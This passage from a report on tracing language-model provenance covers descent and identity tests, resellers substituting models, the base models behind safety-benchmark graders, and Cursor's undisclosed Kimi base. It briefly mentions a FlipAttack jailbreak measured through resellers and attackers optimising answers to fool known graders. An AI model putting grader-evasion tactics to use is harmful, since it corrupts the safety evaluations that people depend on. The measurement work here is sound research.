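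Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on over 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90 to 95% of the parents it reported were correct (its precision), and it found 80 to 90% of the real parent-child pairs (its recall). Using more prompts raised recall but slightly lowered precision, because small resemblances with causes other than parentage also became statistically significant. On the benchmark of small models, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised recall from 56% to 77% and lowered precision from 95% to 92%.

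The choice of controls matters more. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision dropped to 55% on one benchmark and below 10% on the other. All coding models resemble each other somewhat, so if the controls are all general-purpose models, one coding model can seem to descend from another when it doesn't.

The largest models in these experiments had about 4 billion parameters, the most that the team's hardware could handle. Safety researchers often use models with 7 billion or more, so the published error rates may not apply to those models.

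### False matches from shared training data

GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large had the highest match rate of any pair in the small-model benchmark, at 64%. OpenAI pretrained them separately on the same data, so they are two base models. Qwen1.5-0.5B and Sailor-0.5B came close, at 61%, because Sailor's developers made it by continuing to pretrain the Qwen model. Nikolić and colleagues list both Qwen and Sailor as pretrained models. One can't tell from match rates alone that the Qwen pair shares weights and the GPT-2 pair doesn't.

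In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) constructed a case in which the test by Nikolić and colleagues wrongly indicates descent. They compared Pythia-1.4B with Pythia-1.4B-deduped, which EleutherAI trained in a separate run on the same text with duplicates removed. The two models matched on 79.8% of prompts, while a fine-tune of Pythia-1.4B matched its parent on only 77.1%. With ten unrelated models as controls, the test gave the deduped model a p-value of about 10⁻⁵, which is strong but misleading evidence that it descended from Pythia-1.4B.

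This case was deliberately hard because the prompts came from text that both Pythia models had probably trained on. But developers routinely pretrain several sizes of a model on much the same data, so a census that relied on matching answers could count several base models as one. Including the supposed parent's siblings among the controls should reduce this error, because the suspect would then have to resemble the parent more than it resembles the siblings. A student model trained on a teacher's answers could cause false matches in the same way.

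### Using the order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid the problem by testing for traces of the order in which a model was trained on its data. Developers usually shuffle the data randomly, so this order differs between separate training runs. Models memorize recent examples slightly better than earlier ones, and a trace of the order survives fine-tuning. The researchers compare this to a *palimpsest*, a parchment on which older writing remains faintly visible under the new.

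For each training example xᵢ, the tester measures how probable the suspect model finds the text and notes the example's position tᵢ in the original training run. The test statistic is the Spearman correlation between the two:

ρ(log p(xᵢ), tᵢ).

If the suspect is independent of that run, the order is random with respect to the suspect, and the correlation should be close to zero however much text the two models share. This gives an exact p-value, much as shuffling the hidden units did for tests on weights. Some texts are easier for any model to predict, which adds noise. Subtracting the log-probabilities that an independent model of similar ability assigns to the same texts removes much of this noise.

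The correlations are small, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. The z-score for a correlation ρ over n examples is roughly ρ√n. A correlation of 0.01 over 10,000 examples gives a z-score of 1, which is no evidence, but the same correlation over a million examples gives a z-score of 10 and a p-value of about 10⁻²³.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The p-value was around 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six. The three clearest failures were small models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text after fine-tuning. According to the test, Pythia-2.8B-deduped, which researchers often use to study how models change during training, seems to have been trained on data that still contained duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰), contrary to the public record.

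The test can work on an API that returns only text. For OLMo-7B, three million prompts with one sampled answer each gave a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. The team estimated that such a test would cost about $180 on an API priced like GPT-4.1 mini.

The main obstacle is that the tester has to know the order of the training data. Pythia and OLMo have public training data, but Alibaba and Meta don't publish the order used for Qwen and Llama, so only those companies could run the test on their models. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could release the order of one harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

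One version of the test works on text of unknown origin and could help identify the model that wrote a dataset. Of its two methods, the one that needs less compute looks for phrases in the text that overlap with different stages of the training data. It needed several hundred thousand tokens even when the model was unmodified. The other method retrains the last part of the original model on reshuffled data and checks whether the text fits the original better than the retrained copies. Using existing OLMo 2 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters, this method reached a median p-value of 0.0014 with 640 tokens, though the results varied widely.

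A positive result doesn't necessarily mean that the suspect model inherited the original's weights. The null hypothesis is that the suspect is independent of the original's training run, and a student trained on enough of the original's output isn't fully independent of that run. The signal from such a student would probably be much weaker than from a fine-tune.

### A map of likelihoods

Testing every possible pair in a large collection is slow, since 1,018 models form 517,653 pairs. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) takes a cheaper approach. It describes each of 1,018 models by how probable the model finds the same fixed set of texts:

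(log p(x₁), log p(x₂), …, log p(x_N)).

After centering, the squared distance between two of these lists approximates the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Each model needs to run only once, and its list can be compared with any other model's to estimate the distance between them.

Such a map could provide a shortlist of likely parents for an undocumented model. It doesn't give a p-value for descent, and models trained on similar data can be close together without being related. Placing a model on the map also requires the probability the model assigns to a given text, which a typical chat API doesn't return.

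### Which methods survive fine-tuning

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared eight methods on LeaFBench, a benchmark they built from 149 versions of models in the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and TinyLlama families. The versions include fine-tunes, merges, quantized copies and models run with different system prompts. The researchers scored every pairing of the 149 versions with 13 source models.

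The table gives each method's *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one. A perfect method has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Evidence | All pairs | Full fine-tuning | Adapters | Quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuRef | weights | 0.994 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Standard-deviation curves | weights | 0.995 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
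| REEF | activations | 0.896 | 0.843 | 0.986 | 0.851 |
| Gradient statistics | gradients | 0.798 | 0.731 | 0.772 | 0.749 |
| TRAP | answers | 0.712 | 0.619 | 0.661 | 0.743 |
| Model Equality Testing | answers | 0.654 | 0.505 | 0.509 | 0.589 |
| LLMmap | answers | 0.632 | 0.535 | 0.566 | 0.551 |
| Sentence embeddings | answers | 0.581 | 0.542 | 0.532 | 0.534 |

Fine-tuning hardly affects the two methods that use the weights directly. The scores of the methods that use answers fall to between 0.505 and 0.619, close to guessing. The best of these answer-based methods, TRAP, searches for strange strings of text that make the source model give one particular answer, then checks whether the suspect model gives it too.

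Model Equality Testing is an identity test, so it should treat a fine-tuned copy as a different model. Its score of 0.505 is therefore less of a failure than it looks, but it would be a serious problem for anyone who used the test to trace descent.

Accuracy figures from this benchmark can be misleading. The answer-based methods were right on 82 to 89% of pairs. But if the 149 versions are spread about evenly over the seven underlying models, a method that always answered "unrelated" would be right about 86% of the time, because at least six pairs in seven would be unrelated.

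Shao and colleagues also found that answer-based methods did worse when the source was a pretrained model than when it was an assistant. They suspect that pretrained models give more varied answers, which makes a stable pattern harder to find. This is a problem for a census, whose purpose is to identify the pretrained model. It would often be better to compare the model being tested with the official assistant version, then work back to the base model.

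### Stemma: looking for shared mistakes

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, July 2026) reports the strongest results so far for descent tests based on answers. Its method uses multiple-choice questions, so differences in wording don't matter. The name comes from manuscript studies, where scholars use shared variants to work out which copy came from which.

To build a fingerprint, the method gives the source model 3,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. It repeats each question with the options in different positions and keeps those on which the source consistently makes the same mistake by a wide margin. It drops questions on which an unrelated model often makes that mistake too. The best 40 questions become the fingerprint. The suspect model answers each one with the options in four different orders, and its score is the share of these 160 answers that match the source's mistakes.

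In one example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same answer as Qwen2.5-7B on 39 of the 40 questions. Qwen3-1.7B, which has a different base model, matched it on 10, the number expected from random guessing among four options. On 40 randomly chosen questions, the gap was much smaller (32 matches versus 21) because capable models tend to give the same correct answers.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin tested Stemma on 770 pairs drawn from 56 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. It had an AUC of 0.967 and found 87.8% of the related pairs when the threshold was set to allow 1% false positives. The benchmark includes three groups of Qwen models with similar designs and training but different origins, so it tests for some false matches within a developer's own models. Even at that 1% rate, a census that compared one undocumented model with 30 unrelated candidates would have a 26% chance of at least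 one false match, if the errors were independent.

Nikolić and colleagues' test had an AUC of only 0.556 on these pairs, largely because of the prompt format. Assistants normally receive a message inside a *chat template*, the markup that separates the user's words from the model's. An assistant that receives half a sentence this way may comment on it instead of continuing it. When every model received plain text, the test's AUC rose to 0.988, slightly above Stemma's 0.965 under the same conditions. At a 1% false-positive rate, Stemma still found 89.8% of related pairs, compared with 81.6% for the best alternative.

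These results suggest that the word-matching test can work on models well above 4 billion parameters if the tester controls the prompt format. Users of a commercial chat API usually don't control it, so Stemma is the better choice there. However, Stemma needs the source model's probabilities to build the fingerprint, so the tester has to be able to run the candidate base model. ZeroPrint, a method from *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), measures how answers change when the tester replaces words in a prompt but keeps its meaning. It scored 0.617 on the main benchmark. Stemma's own developers made the comparison, so a test by another group would be useful.

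A provider that deliberately disguises its model can defeat any of these answer-based tests.

### Is this the advertised model?

*Model Equality Testing* addresses the identity question. The tester sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of a model and to the endpoint under suspicion, collecting many answers from each. The null hypothesis is that both sets of answers come from the same probability distribution. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, compares similarity within each set with similarity between the sets:

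MMD² = (average similarity within set 1) + (average similarity within set 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets).

Suppose the trusted answers have an average similarity of 0.60 to one another, and the endpoint's answers have an average of 0.62. If the average similarity between the two sets is 0.61, the result is 0 and the sets look alike. If it is 0.50, the result is 0.22. To check whether such a difference could be chance, the tester pools all the answers, splits them at random many times and counts how often a random split gives a result at least as large.

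A rejection shows that the endpoint behaves differently from the trusted copy, but not why. The provider might be running another model, or the right model in quantized form or with an added system prompt. To identify the model, LLMmap compares the endpoint's answers to a fixed set of questions with those of known models, then reports the closest match and its distance. If the real model isn't on its list, the closest match will be wrong.

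### Unofficial resellers in published research

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence that the model named in a paper may not be the one that ran. It studies *shadow APIs*, services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where they send the requests. These resellers have many academic customers because OpenAI's API isn't directly available in China, Russia and several other countries, and official prices can be too high for students.

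The team started with papers accepted at two 2024 conferences, ICLR (machine learning) and ACL (language processing). Of these, 2,113 had public code. The team identified 92 projects that called language model APIs, and 21 of them (23%) used at least one shadow API. They then searched GitHub for the web addresses of those shadow APIs, looked for further resellers in the code they found, and repeated the search until nothing new appeared. They found 17 services used in 187 papers, of which 116 had passed peer review.

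Only the 21 of 92 can serve as a rate, because the 187 papers came from a search specifically for users of shadow APIs. With only 92 projects, the uncertainty is wide, from about 15% to 32%. The rate may also be too high. The 92 projects are 4% of the papers with code, which seems low for conferences with so much work on language models. If the search missed many projects that called an official API, the real share of reseller users is smaller. A reseller's address in the code also doesn't prove that the published results came through it.

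The operators of 15 of the 17 services gave no clear information about who they were. The team chose three services, which they call A, E and H, and tested eight models on each between September and December 2025. For 11 of these 24 endpoints, LLMmap's closest match was not the advertised model. Three others matched the advertised model, but at an unusually large distance.

| Advertised model | Closest match, with the service |
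|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B-Chat (A and E) |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 (H) |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o (A); Qwen2.5-7B (H) |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash (A and E) |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 (A); Gemma-2-9B (H) |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat (A and H) |

Only four of the 11 mismatches, two with GLM and one each with Qwen2.5 and Gemma, point to a different developer. DeepSeek-Chat and DeepSeek-Reasoner are the non-thinking and thinking modes of one model, so confusing them wouldn't change the base model. For a count of base models by developer, the audit suggests errors at 4 of 24 endpoints (17%) instead of 11 (46%). Any of the 11 could still matter in a study of how a model behaves.

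Model Equality Testing gave broadly similar evidence of a problem, rejecting equality in 40 of 66 comparisons, including 13 of 18 on two sets of harmful requests. The differences were sometimes large enough to change a safety result. When the team used a jailbreak called FlipAttack on Gemini-2.5-flash, the official API's answers on one of these sets scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while answers from all three resellers scored about 0.67. A paper that relied on one of these resellers would therefore have made Google's model look safer than it was.

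LLMmap named the correct model for Gemini-2.5-flash at all three resellers, though. The same endpoints scored about 37% on a medical exam, compared with 84% for the official API. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may be running the real model with its reasoning reduced or turned off to save money. If so, a census would record the right base model for a paper that used these resellers, but the paper's results would still be wrong for the model as Google offers it.

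### What a mismatch proves

The team checked both methods on six endpoints it had set up itself, three running the advertised model and three running a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the cases with the advertised model and missed 5% of the substitutions. Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%. At LLMmap's rate, 24 endpoints running the advertised model would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so false alarms alone are unlikely to explain 11 failures.

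That calibration supports flagging an endpoint more than it supports naming the replacement. Both endpoints that matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. A model of that size should have done far worse. It seems more likely that the resellers were running another strong model that wasn't on LLMmap's list, or GPT-5 itself with altered settings, than that the team's explanation is right and a substitute can resemble the advertised model on standard tests. A census should record these two endpoints as "not confirmed" rather than as GLM.

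Zhang, Jiang and colleagues describe a fingerprint match only as evidence consistent with substitution, since it can't prove which model was running or whether the reseller meant to deceive anyone. Passing the tests doesn't prove that an endpoint is genuine, either. The researchers don't extend their results to the 14 services they didn't test. Resellers can also change models at any time, so tests from late 2025 can't show what an endpoint was running when someone collected data for a 2024 paper. The researchers didn't try to reproduce any of the 187 papers, so nobody knows how many contain wrong results.

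For new work, the team recommends that researchers publish the endpoint's address and the dates of access, repeat short identity checks during data collection, and save every raw answer. Saved answers would let others run some tests later, as long as a trusted copy of the model still exists. It is already too late to test the endpoints used in many older papers, because four of the 17 services had shut down by the time the team finished writing.

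## What benchmarks and products disclose

All of these tests try to recover a fact that somebody already knows. Whoever made a grader or a coding assistant knows which model they started from and could write it down. An adequate disclosure would give five things:

- the exact version that ran, such as a dated API snapshot or a file revision;
- the parent model;
- the base model;
- the model's role in the study or product;
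- the access route, meaning whether someone ran the weights directly or sent requests to the developer, a cloud service or a reseller.

Researchers can meet this standard even when a developer keeps its pretraining secret. For example, "GPT-4o, November 2024 snapshot, grader, through OpenAI's own API, base model undisclosed" is a complete entry, while "An LLM judge scored the answers" is incomplete because it gives only the model's role.

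### The models that grade safety benchmarks

A benchmark of harmful behavior can produce far more answers than people can read, so researchers usually use a model to identify the harmful ones. HarmBench and StrongREJECT, both from 2024, test whether attacks can make a model comply with harmful requests, and each comes with its own graders. Meta's Llama Guard and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard are safety filters that researchers also use as graders.

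| Grader or filter | Parent model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, main grader | Llama 2 13B Chat | Llama 2 13B |
| HarmBench, validation grader | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B |
| StrongREJECT, rubric grader | none (GPT-4 Turbo with a prompt) | undisclosed (OpenAI) |
| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned grader | Gemma 2B | Gemma 2B |
| WildGuard | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Mistral 7B v0.3 |
| Llama Guard | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B |
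| Llama Guard 2 | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Llama Guard 4 | Llama 4 Scout | Llama 4 Scout |

Each model's developer names the starting model in a paper or on a model page, so tracing it takes minutes. Llama Guard 3 1B starts from Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta made by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, so it has the same base model as the larger Llama Guard 3 filter.

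A grader's base model tends to go unreported when another team uses the grader. A paper that reports scoring answers "with the HarmBench classifier" used a Llama model without naming Llama. "Llama Guard" alone identifies the family but leaves four possible base models. The base model is even less certain for StrongREJECT's rubric grader, which consists of instructions that anyone can give to any capable model, so two teams can both report StrongREJECT scores that were graded by different models.

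HarmBench also shows how a grader can be related to the models it scores. Its main grader was fine-tuned from Llama 2 13B Chat, which is one of the models tested in the original study. This overlap doesn't by itself make the scores wrong, and HarmBench's developers checked the grader against human judgments. But a reader who sees only the list of tested models can't tell that the overlap exists.

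Graders with different base models can also overlap because they were trained on outputs from the same developer's models. The smaller StrongREJECT grader was trained to imitate the GPT-4 Turbo grader's scores, and GPT-4 labeled much of WildGuard's training data. A count of base models treats the two as unrelated, since the StrongREJECT grader is built on Google's weights and WildGuard on Mistral's. But both may have learned from OpenAI's models to miss the same harms, so their agreement that an answer is harmless is weaker evidence than it looks.

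JailbreakBench similarly uses Llama 3 70B Instruct to decide whether an attack succeeded. AgentHarm, which tests whether AI agents will carry out harmful tasks, uses GPT-4o as its judge. Among newer filters, Alibaba built Qwen3Guard from Qwen3 models, and OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard from its open-weight gpt-oss models. OpenAI never released a version of gpt-oss from before assistant training, so gpt-oss itself has to stand in for that filter's base model.

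### When the grader is related to the model's teacher

In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Dawei Li and colleagues measured what happens when the grader is related to the model that wrote a student model's training data. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each set of answers. The three teachers then graded the students on two benchmarks of general helpfulness, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

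A high score from its own teacher doesn't prove favoritism, because the student may really be better. The team therefore compared how two graders scored the same student. Let WR(i, j) be the win rate that grader i gives to the student of teacher j. For graders i and j, the average win rate of i's student is

AVG(i, j) = (WR(i, i) + WR(j, i)) / 2,

and the preference leakage score is

½ × [(WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)) / AVG(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)) / AVG(j, i)].

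Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives that student 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. If Gemini favors its own student by the same amount, the preference leakage score is 20%. If both graders gave each student the same win rate, the score would be zero.

For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, the score averaged about 24% with Mistral students and 28% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16% with Mistral students and 22% with Qwen students, but it was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The bias can therefore be large, but it doesn't always appear, and these experiments don't explain why it was nearly absent for one pair of graders. The effect was weaker when the grader and the teacher were different models from the same developer, at about 9% for models from the same series and 3% for models from different series.

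The students being compared all started from the same weights, so a table of their base models would list Mistral 7B for every one. To notice the problem, a reader would also need to know the students' teachers and the grader. Because the experiments measured helpfulness, the size of the effect on safety scores is unknown. A safety grader applies a narrower test, which might leave less room for taste, although deciding what is "harmful" also requires judgment in many benchmark cases.

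### How Composer 2's origin came out

Products are harder to trace than benchmarks, since a company can sell access to a model without publishing its weights or a paper. The best-documented case is Composer 2, a model in Cursor, a programming tool made by the American company Anysphere. In a similar case earlier, in late 2025, KrASIA's *Coding tools Cursor and Windsurf found using Chinese AI in latest releases* described two of the most popular American coding assistants as relying on Chinese models.

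Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026 as "frontier-level coding intelligence". According to VentureBeat, the company attributed the model's improvement to its first continued pretraining run, which gave it a stronger base for reinforcement learning. Continued pretraining starts from an existing model, which Cursor did not name at launch.

A developer who posts as Fynn identified Composer 2's base model within hours. Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that let Fynn read outgoing requests. One of them contained the model's internal name, "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, and 0317 is probably a date. VentureBeat later reported that the previous model, Composer 1.5, had blocked this kind of interception, and that Cursor soon blocked it for Composer 2 too. The discovery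 therefore depended on a careless name and a brief gap in security, not on the statistical tests for descent.

Cursor's Lee Robinson confirmed the connection the same day. He said about a quarter of the total compute went into the starting model and the rest into Cursor's own training. Co-founder Aman Sanger said not mentioning Kimi in the launch post was a miss. Moonshot said it was proud to provide the foundation and that Cursor had access through an authorized commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, which hosts models.

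Cursor disclosed much more in its next publication, the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The Cursor Research Team names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and gives its size, 1.04 trillion parameters with 32 billion active for each token. The team compared candidate models on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, on coding knowledge and on keeping track of a program's state. It then continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on mostly code, fine-tuned it briefly on coding tasks and applied reinforcement learning. Composer 2 matched Kimi K2.5 on one public programming benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, and beat it considerably on another, Terminal-Bench. Rush thanked the team behind Kimi K2.5 in a separate announcement, *A technical report on Composer 2*.

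The team also gave Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B three different amounts of extra training to test whether more pretraining leads to better results after reinforcement learning. None of this training went into the product, but the technical report includes the results, so a census of the models used in the report should include Qwen as well as Kimi.

Cursor calls Kimi K2.5 the base model of Composer 2, but by the stricter definition it is the parent. Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by continuing to pretrain Kimi K2, whose pretrained weights it had already published, so the base model is the pretrained Kimi K2. A study that used Cursor's label would count Composer 2 and an older derivative of Kimi K2 as having different base models.

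Cursor itself named the base model for the next version, Composer 2.5. Its product page, *Composer*, describes the model as built on the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint, with 85% of the compute going into Cursor's additional training. Cursor also says there that it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. If Cursor releases that model as Composer, the name will refer to models with two unrelated bases.

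Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that Cursor was renamed Grok Build on November 30, 2026. Grok is also the name of a model family that xAI developed. A safety paper that tested "Grok Build" could easily be counted as a study of a Grok model, even if the researchers had selected Composer 2.5, which descends from Kimi K2. Only reporting the exact model version would prevent this mistake.

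### What the Kimi licence asked for

Moonshot's licence could have made the disclosure compulsory. It is the permissive MIT licence with one added condition, which a user quoted on Hacker News when Kimi K2.5 came out. A commercial product that uses the model or a derivative must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 in its interface if it has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month.

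Anysphere was well above the revenue limit, having announced annualized revenue of more than $1 billion in November 2025, or about $83 million a month. VentureBeat concluded that Cursor may not have been meeting the attribution requirement at first. Moonshot's statement about the Fireworks partnership shows that Cursor had permission to use the model, but not whether the partnership's terms included the same display requirement. Cursor didn't do what the public licence requires of a company its size, but that doesn't prove it broke an agreement.

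Moonshot introduced the condition with Kimi K2 in July 2025. Within days, *A new kind of badgeware license?* (Maffulli, 2025) raised it on a mailing list of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open source. "Badgeware" is software whose licence requires users to display the maker's name. Such a licence is attractive for tracing models because it covers derivatives and puts the name where customers can see it. But the requirement applies only to the biggest commercial products, not to researchers who fine-tune Kimi and publish a paper, and enforcement depends on the developer noticing a violation and objecting.

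Moonshot changed its licence terms when it released the weights of the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 in July 2026, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026).

### Tenet named its starting model at launch

Harvey, an American company that sells AI tools to law firms, announced its first model, Tenet, as "a Kimi K3 base" that it had post-trained with Fireworks for long legal tasks. It did so even though it had at least as much reason as Cursor to worry about how customers would react to a Chinese model. The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* pointed out that an OpenAI-backed company was using Chinese weights for privileged client work.

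That sentence gives the parent model, the kind of training and the partner. This is enough for a count, and getting it didn't require intercepting any traffic. However, the sentence doesn't distinguish the finished Kimi K3 assistant from an earlier checkpoint, which would matter for an experiment on the effects of assistant training.

The comparison shows that a company with sensitive customers can name a Chinese parent model on the first day and still launch the product. Two companies are too few to show how common disclosure or concealment is. Known cases of concealment can't give a rate either, because they leave out any that nobody has discovered.

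### Congress looks for Chinese models

On November 20, 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a 50-page report on which AI models companies use, based on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. Their first finding is that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use is "hard to track". The chairmen write in their foreword that a model can be downloaded once, adapted, renamed and passed into other products without any disclosure of its origin.

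The companies' answers include details that a search of papers or repositories could not have found. Airbnb uses customized Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). DoorDash had authorized and deployed 25 Chinese model families for nontrivial use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing costs for each. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or had a contract with one. Such use is hard to track mainly because downloading a model creates no invoice.

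The committees have weaker evidence for how widespread the use is. They cite a 41% share for Chinese models in a year of downloads from the leading repository, but downloads are an unreliable guide to use. They call their three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", and the three can't be used to estimate how many other users there are, because two of them were already suspected when the inquiry began. The House Select Committee on China named Airbnb and Anysphere when it opened the inquiry in April, a month after Fynn's discovery about Composer 2.

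The report also has an open political purpose. The headline of the *Joint Investigation Report* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) accuses China of wanting American companies "addicted" to its models. Both chairmen are Republicans, and the April announcement, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), referred to "Chinese Communist AI models". The inquiry was about Chinese models from the start, so it provides little evidence of undisclosed use of Llama, Gemma or Mistral, which are just as easy to download and rename.

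Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported that none of the three companies immediately answered The Record's request for comment. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that the report was important and that companies would always put cost before security.

Some of the report's own evidence weakens the chairmen's central comparison of Chinese models to Huawei telecommunications equipment, which Congress had to pay $5 billion to replace. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one deeply embedded model could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. Airbnb's Qwen models run on a US provider's servers. These facts make the models look easier to remove than Huawei's equipment, though a model's behavior can be a security problem wherever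 it runs.

The finding about tracking does not depend on the Huawei comparison. Two congressional committees needed seven months, formal document requests and the cooperation of three companies to learn which models those companies used, and an academic team does not have a committee's authority.

The 12 recommendations include a standard for documenting where models come from and an AI bill of materials, which lists a system's components. Another would bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver. If suppliers can lose federal contracts by naming a Chinese parent model, they have more reason to leave it out, so the documentation standard would need some independent check.

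### Why companies leave it out

Companies seldom explain why they don't disclose a base model. Sanger described Cursor's silence as an omission. VentureBeat inferred two motives: Anysphere's valuation of nearly $30 billion depended on being seen as an AI research company, and a Chinese origin was politically sensitive. Both are plausible, but Cursor gave neither as a reason. Cursor confirmed the facts within hours and published a full technical report within days, which suggests it was not determined to keep the model's origin secret.

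When OpenAI withheld the size, architecture and training methods of GPT-4 in 2023, it cited competition and the safety implications of large models. These are better reasons for withholding training details than a parent model's name. A competitor who learns that Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5 still doesn't have Cursor's data or its reinforcement learning environments. For a company that pretrains its own models, the equivalent disclosure would be whether two releases share a pretraining run, which would reveal something about the pace of its research.

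Benchmark developers might also withhold a grader's base model because attackers who know the grader can search for answers that fool it instead of answers that are really harmful. HarmBench deals with this by providing a separate validation grader for developing attacks and keeping the main grader for the final score. Both graders are public. Hiding the grader's base model would add little protection and would prevent others from checking for overlaps.

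### Indexes, component lists and legal duties

One way to compare the remedies is to ask whether each would have revealed Kimi K2.5 on the day Cursor launched Composer 2.

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores large developers on how much they publish about their models. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 41 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The index puts pressure on companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba, but it didn't cover Anysphere or any other company that mainly adapts open-weight models, so it would not have helped with Anysphere's Composer 2.

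The *2025 AI Agent Index* is more relevant because it covers 30 products and records which models they run on. Except for those from the leading developers and Chinese companies, nearly all the agents depended on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. But its researchers relied on public information and correspondence with the developers. When Composer 2 launched, public information suggested that it was Cursor's own model, so an index that relied on that information would have left out the base model too.

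The European Open Source AI Index records model descent most thoroughly, with a field for each entry's base model. In the list accompanying a guide by Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025), updated in August 2026, 13 of 123 models have their base model marked "unspecified", "unknown" or "undisclosed", and two others have a question mark. The 13 include well-known models such as Qwen, GPT OSS, Grok 2 and Kimi K2.5. These labels are clearer than a blank field.

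Some of the filled-in entries also don't name the base model. For Skywork-OR1, the index gives DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which is a parent and not a base model. It lists Guru-32B and SynLogic-32B as their own base models, although both were developed from Qwen2.5-32B. Searching the index for "Qwen" would find three of its derivatives and miss these two, even though the index is a careful public record by people who know the subject.

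An AI bill of materials would make the supplier responsible for the record. CycloneDX, a common format, has a field for a component's ancestors, so the entry for Composer 2 could have named Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2 in machine-readable form. But the record depends on what the supplier enters. Erfan and colleagues gave popular models on Hugging Face low completeness scores, using a program that could only collect what the uploaders had written. If a supplier leaves out the parent model, the bill of materials will look complete but be wrong. A buyer could reduce that risk by requiring a bill of materials in the contract, which gives the supplier a reason to be accurate, and by testing a sample of the models.

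The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to disclose. It places obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models, and a company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, the indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

Composer 2 appears to pass easily. If Kimi K2.5 accounts for a quarter of the total compute and Cursor's training for three quarters, the modification used

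0.75 / 0.25 = 3

times the compute of the original, or nine times the threshold. For Composer 2.5, with 85% of the compute in Cursor's training, the ratio is about 5.7. These are Cursor's rounded figures, and the Commission might measure compute differently, but the margin is wide.

A provider under the Act has to publish a summary of the content used for training, and the Commission's template for that summary has a line for any earlier models the new one derives from. So a company in Cursor's position that offers such a model in the EU should have to name the parent model publicly. This is the only remedy here that would have required Cursor to name Kimi K2.5, though a regulator would still have to enforce it.

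But the threshold leaves out most derivatives. Training compute for a model of a given size is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so supervised fine-tuning on the scale of DeepSeek-R1's uses about a thousandth of the threshold. Nearly every model that a safety team fine-tunes for an experiment would also fall below it, as would most small commercial products. The Act also exempts models developed and used only for scientific research.

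Journals, conferences and benchmark maintainers are better placed than regulators to ask about those models. Their submission forms could require the five items for every model that ran, including graders and filters, and accept "undisclosed" but not a blank. Authors would need only a few minutes per model, because when they submit they still have the code and know where they sent their requests.

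## Estimating true shares from incomplete records

Better disclosure would help with future papers, but counts of the models used in published papers have to rely on existing records. Those records omit some uses of a model and include others that never happened. If researchers measure how often each error occurs, they can correct the count and report a margin of error.

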